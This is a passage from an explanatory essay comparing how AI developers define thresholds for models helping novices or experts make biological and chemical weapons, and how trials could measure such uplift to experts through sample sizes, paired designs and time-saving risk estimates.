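### Whom other developers name

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, is close to OpenAI's High. It covers significant help to individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, in making or obtaining weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The upper threshold, CB-2, covers help to groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the weapons must have the potential to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Like OpenAI's framework, this pairs modestly trained people with known weapons at the lower level and capable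 people with new weapons at the upper one.

Anthropic's example of basic training for CB-1 is a degree, which is more demanding than the introductory course OpenAI once used as its example. A trial with science graduates would therefore fit CB-1 better than it would have fitted OpenAI's original example. Anthropic's CB-2 describes teams and their resources, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "an expert", which suggests one person.

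Google DeepMind defines potential attackers by their resources instead of their training. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets a threshold for uplift to actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. This wording could cover a virologist with little money as well as an undergraduate. Because the threshold includes expected harm, an assessor also has to consider how many people might attack and how much damage they could do, as in the model above.

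Lack of training and lack of money are different obstacles. A rich novice can hire technicians and replace spoiled materials, while an expert may know exactly what to do but be unable to pay for it. AI models mostly supply knowledge, so training is the more natural way to define who benefits from them. Money still matters, because a model's costly errors would stop a poor novice sooner than a rich one.

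None of the three developers has a separate threshold for experts working with known threats, although Google DeepMind's wording can include some of them. The developers may all think that such experts are few and already capable. But the companies have also learned from one another. OpenAI, for example, says that Anthropic's policy and Meta's framework influenced its own. The three developers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent decisions would be.

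### How to measure help to experts

A large advantage of measuring help to experts is that the effects that matter are easier to detect. In the invented example, the danger from experts came from a rise in their success rate from 10% to 20%. A trial would need about 200 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The danger from the 20,000 novices came from a rise from 0.01% to 0.11%, and a trial would need more than 9,000 novices in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. Recruiting 400 specialists would be difficult and expensive, but conceivable.

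Written tests can no longer measure how much a model helps experts. The average virologist scores about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 53.5%, so a virologist who copied all the model's answers would gain more than 30 points without becoming any better at virology. A more informative test would check whether a virologist working with the model did better than the model alone. If so, the virologist would be correcting the model's mistakes, which experts are supposed to do better than novices. If not, expertise would add little on that kind of task, and a novice with the same model might do nearly as well.

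OpenAI made an early version of this comparison for the GPT-4o system card. It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of GPT-4o that answered directly. According to Planned Obsolescence, experts using the internet scored 30–50%, while novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. Novices with GPT-4o therefore outscored experts who had only the internet, but OpenAI still rated the model Low. The scores are hard to interpret because the next system card reported that GPT-4o itself scored about zero on apparently similar questions, and OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between.

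Laboratory projects would avoid the problem of copied answers, but experts might complete a harmless project nearly every time with or without a model. Researchers could instead measure the project's time and cost. They could also ask each expert to complete two similar projects, one with the model and one without, in random order. Experts differ greatly in speed, and comparing each person's two results removes much of that variation. Suppose a typical expert is 1.8 times faster or slower than average, and people who are quick at one project tend to be quick at the other (a correlation of 0.7). Detecting a 25% reduction in time would take about 140 people split between two groups, but fewer than 25 if everyone did both projects.

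Evaluators would still have to estimate how much a saving in time changes the risk. Suppose an expert needs 18 months to make a weapon, and each month there is a 5% chance that the police find out or the attempt otherwise collapses. The expert would have about a 40% chance of finishing. If a model cut the work to 12 months, that chance would rise to about 54%, even if the model taught the expert nothing new. If nothing was likely to interrupt the project, the same saving would add almost nothing to the chance of success.

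For computer work, the natural comparison is with the software that experts already use. As part of its risk assessment, OpenAI had GPT-Rosalind-5.5 design DNA sequences in competition with a free design program. OpenAI set the level of concern at beating the program 80% of the time, and the model fell well short. This test is well suited to measuring help to experts, because a specialist gains nothing from a model that is worse than the tools they already have. It would be less suitable for novices, who might not know how to use the program at all.

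Researchers would also have to decide who counts as an expert. Specialists may gain least in their own subject, since they already know most of what they could learn from a model. Because of SecureBio's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI mentioned laboratory scientists with little computing experience as likely to benefit. A trial that recruited only people with both laboratory and computing skills would miss them. The most useful design would give the same harmless project to undergraduates, graduate students, scientists from neighbouring fields and specialists, each with and without a model. The results would show at which level of training a model helps most, which researchers assume in advance when they divide people into novices and experts.
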